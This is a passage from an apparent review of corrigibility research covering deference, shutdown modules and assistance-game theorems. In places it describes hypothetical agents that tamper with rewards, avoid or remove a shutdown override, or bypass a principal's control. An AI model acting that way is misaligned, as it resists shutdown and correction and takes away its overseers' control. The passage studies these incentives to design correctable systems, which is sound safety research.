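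An adviser defers more than an agent that can choose to wait, because it can only recommend actions, which the principal then carries out or refuses. In the example, an adviser with the wrong belief of 0.95 recommends the action, but the principal refuses in most of the cases where it is bad, so the average is 5 despite the error. This protection disappears if the principal stops checking. A principal who accepts 90 percent of recommendations, whether good or bad, gets an average of 1.8, slightly less than the 2 from letting the agent act alone.

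Advice works better if it includes what the adviser knows. If the assistant in the file example tells the principal the type of code, the principal can allow exactly the two combinations that work, for an average payoff of 2. Always deferring is optimal if the agent can communicate its whole observation. This guarantee fails if the agent has only a limited set of messages. Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing the agent one extra message changes its best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring.

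### Deference as a constraint

All of these agents defer only when their calculations favour it. A designer can instead require deference whatever the agent calculates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) motivates this approach with a negative result about agents that only maximise expected reward over their beliefs in a POMDP. The POMDP has three special features:

- a shutdown action, after which the reward is zero for ever;
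- a tampering action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the highest normal reward;
- catastrophic states to which the reward function wrongly gives positive rewards.

An agent that gets a positive reward for every further step during a catastrophe, and nothing for shutting down, has no reason to stop. If it is patient enough, it does even better by tampering. More accurate beliefs about the state don't help, because the fault is in the rewards.

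Carey's preferred constraint is a small module that detects shutdown commands and overrides everything else. Programmers could verify this short piece of code much more thoroughly than a whole prior and reward function. But his example with the alternative route shows that an override isn't enough. The agent must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and some small incentive to keep it, even when much of its model is wrong. Carey thought such a system was feasible but didn't build one.

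*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives conditions under which an assistance-game agent needs no such module. The agent never keeps running when an attentive principal would have told it to stop, provided that

1. its observations reveal the hidden variable on which the principal's request may depend;
2. it can control whether it shuts down;
3. the principal never requests an unnecessary shutdown;
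4. it knows everything else that the principal observes.

The first and last conditions fail in most of the problems that call for a POMDP in the first place.

A constraint also loses value when the agent is right. In the example, compulsory waiting loses 0.5 if the chance of success really is 0.95. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a case where the loss would be much larger, in which a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not give the toddler a working off switch.

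### Two guarantees from July 2026

Two recent papers prove results about assistance without assuming that the agent starts with the right belief about the principal's goals. Instead, they make strong assumptions about the principal.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, consider $T$ rounds in which the principal's preference $\theta^{(t)}$ may change each time. The principal sees the preference and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Their measure of success is *assistance regret*. If $G^*$ is the total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, and $G$ is the total that the two actually earn, the regret is

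$$R^{\alpha}_T = \alpha\,G^* - G$$

with $\alpha = 1-1/e$, or about 0.63. Their algorithms run in polynomial time, and the regret grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$. The average reward therefore approaches at least 63 percent of what the best pair would earn. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two complexity classes that theorists believe to be different are equal. If the principal and assistant agree on a code in advance, so that the principal can signal a change of policy through a sequence of actions, the growth falls to about $\sqrt T$.

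The assistant needs no model of the human, so a wrong one can't mislead it. It learns from the reward, which it sees after every round. The agent in the peanut example lacks this reward. The theorem also assumes that the principal knows the current preference and runs the paper's algorithm, which works out what a central planner would have both players do and then plays the principal's part. Preferences may change, but not in response to the assistant's actions. The average regret bound also falls slowly. With four actions per player and hidden constants of 1, it takes about $10^{15}$ rounds to reach 0.1 without a code and eight billion with one.

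Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a robot that is too sure of the wrong goal. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. The first possible shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong block scores −1. The person, who moves first, wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.2.

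A literal robot assumes that the person simply builds what they want. Someone who wants the second shape is equally likely to start at the side or on top, so a block at the side raises the robot's belief in the first shape only from 0.2 to 0.33. The robot then puts its block on top and completes the second shape, even though the person wants the first. If the person had started on top, the robot would have been even more confident in the second shape, so no move lets the person correct it. This holds for any prior below one third, however rational the robot assumes people to be.

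Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead propose a robot that expects to be taught. It assumes that a person who wants the second shape will start by placing a block on top, because a literal robot that sometimes errs is then more likely to respond usefully. If the person starts with a block at the side, the goal is therefore certainly the first shape. They prove that, in a class of games they call action-separable, this reasoning identifies the goal in one step and leads to optimal play from then on.

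In such games, every goal has its own signalling actions, and the person loses nothing by using them. The proof also assumes that the person is perfectly rational, reasons about the robot in the way the robot expects, knows the robot's prior, and has one of the goals the robot considers. The only test was the block-building example.

The new robot, which expects people to teach it, can do worse than the literal one if they don't. Suppose people want the first shape 20 percent of the time, as the prior says, and just build what they want. The literal robot then earns 1.6 on average, while the new robot earns only 1.2 because it misreads everyone who wants the second shape but starts at the side. If people do teach, the new robot earns 2 and the literal robot still earns 1.6. This matches Milli and Dragan's finding that wrongly expecting to be taught is the worst mismatch. Lazarski and Fernández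 Fisac reply that their robot responds more strongly to what people do, whether or not its model of them is accurate, and so gives people more control over the result. Anyone who learns the convention can get either shape from it, but nobody can get the first shape from the literal robot.

### Is uncertainty enough?

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether it is a "feature" or a "bug" that an assistance-game agent decides for itself when to obey. Both sides accept the theorems but disagree about how often the theorems' conditions will hold.

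Proponents of uncertainty argue that it gives the agent its own reason to preserve the off switch, so designers don't have to anticipate every way around it. It also lets the agent ignore a toddler and correct a principal's mistakes, which an agent that always obeys can't do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent with too little uncertainty will be hard to correct. Milli and colleagues want agents eventually to judge for themselves which orders to follow, but recommend that they err towards obedience while their models are unreliable.

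Carey objects that deference based on a model fails in the same circumstances as the model. An agent rarely needs an off switch unless its beliefs or rewards are wrong, and if they are badly wrong, it may not respect the switch. In the game Garber and colleagues study, even agents with correct models sometimes bypass a rational principal.

In the ±10 example, suppose an agent puts the chance of success at 0.95, but the designer thinks there is some probability $w$ that the true figure is 0.6. Compared with waiting, letting the agent act gains 0.5 if the agent is right and loses 3 if it is wrong, so the designer should make the agent wait if $w$ exceeds one in seven. If the designer can express the doubt in the model, a supporter of the uncertainty approach would put $w$ into the agent's prior instead, and the agent would then choose to wait without being forced. This doesn't work for a reversed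 sign or two actions that the software confuses, because the agent would process the added doubt with the same faulty code.
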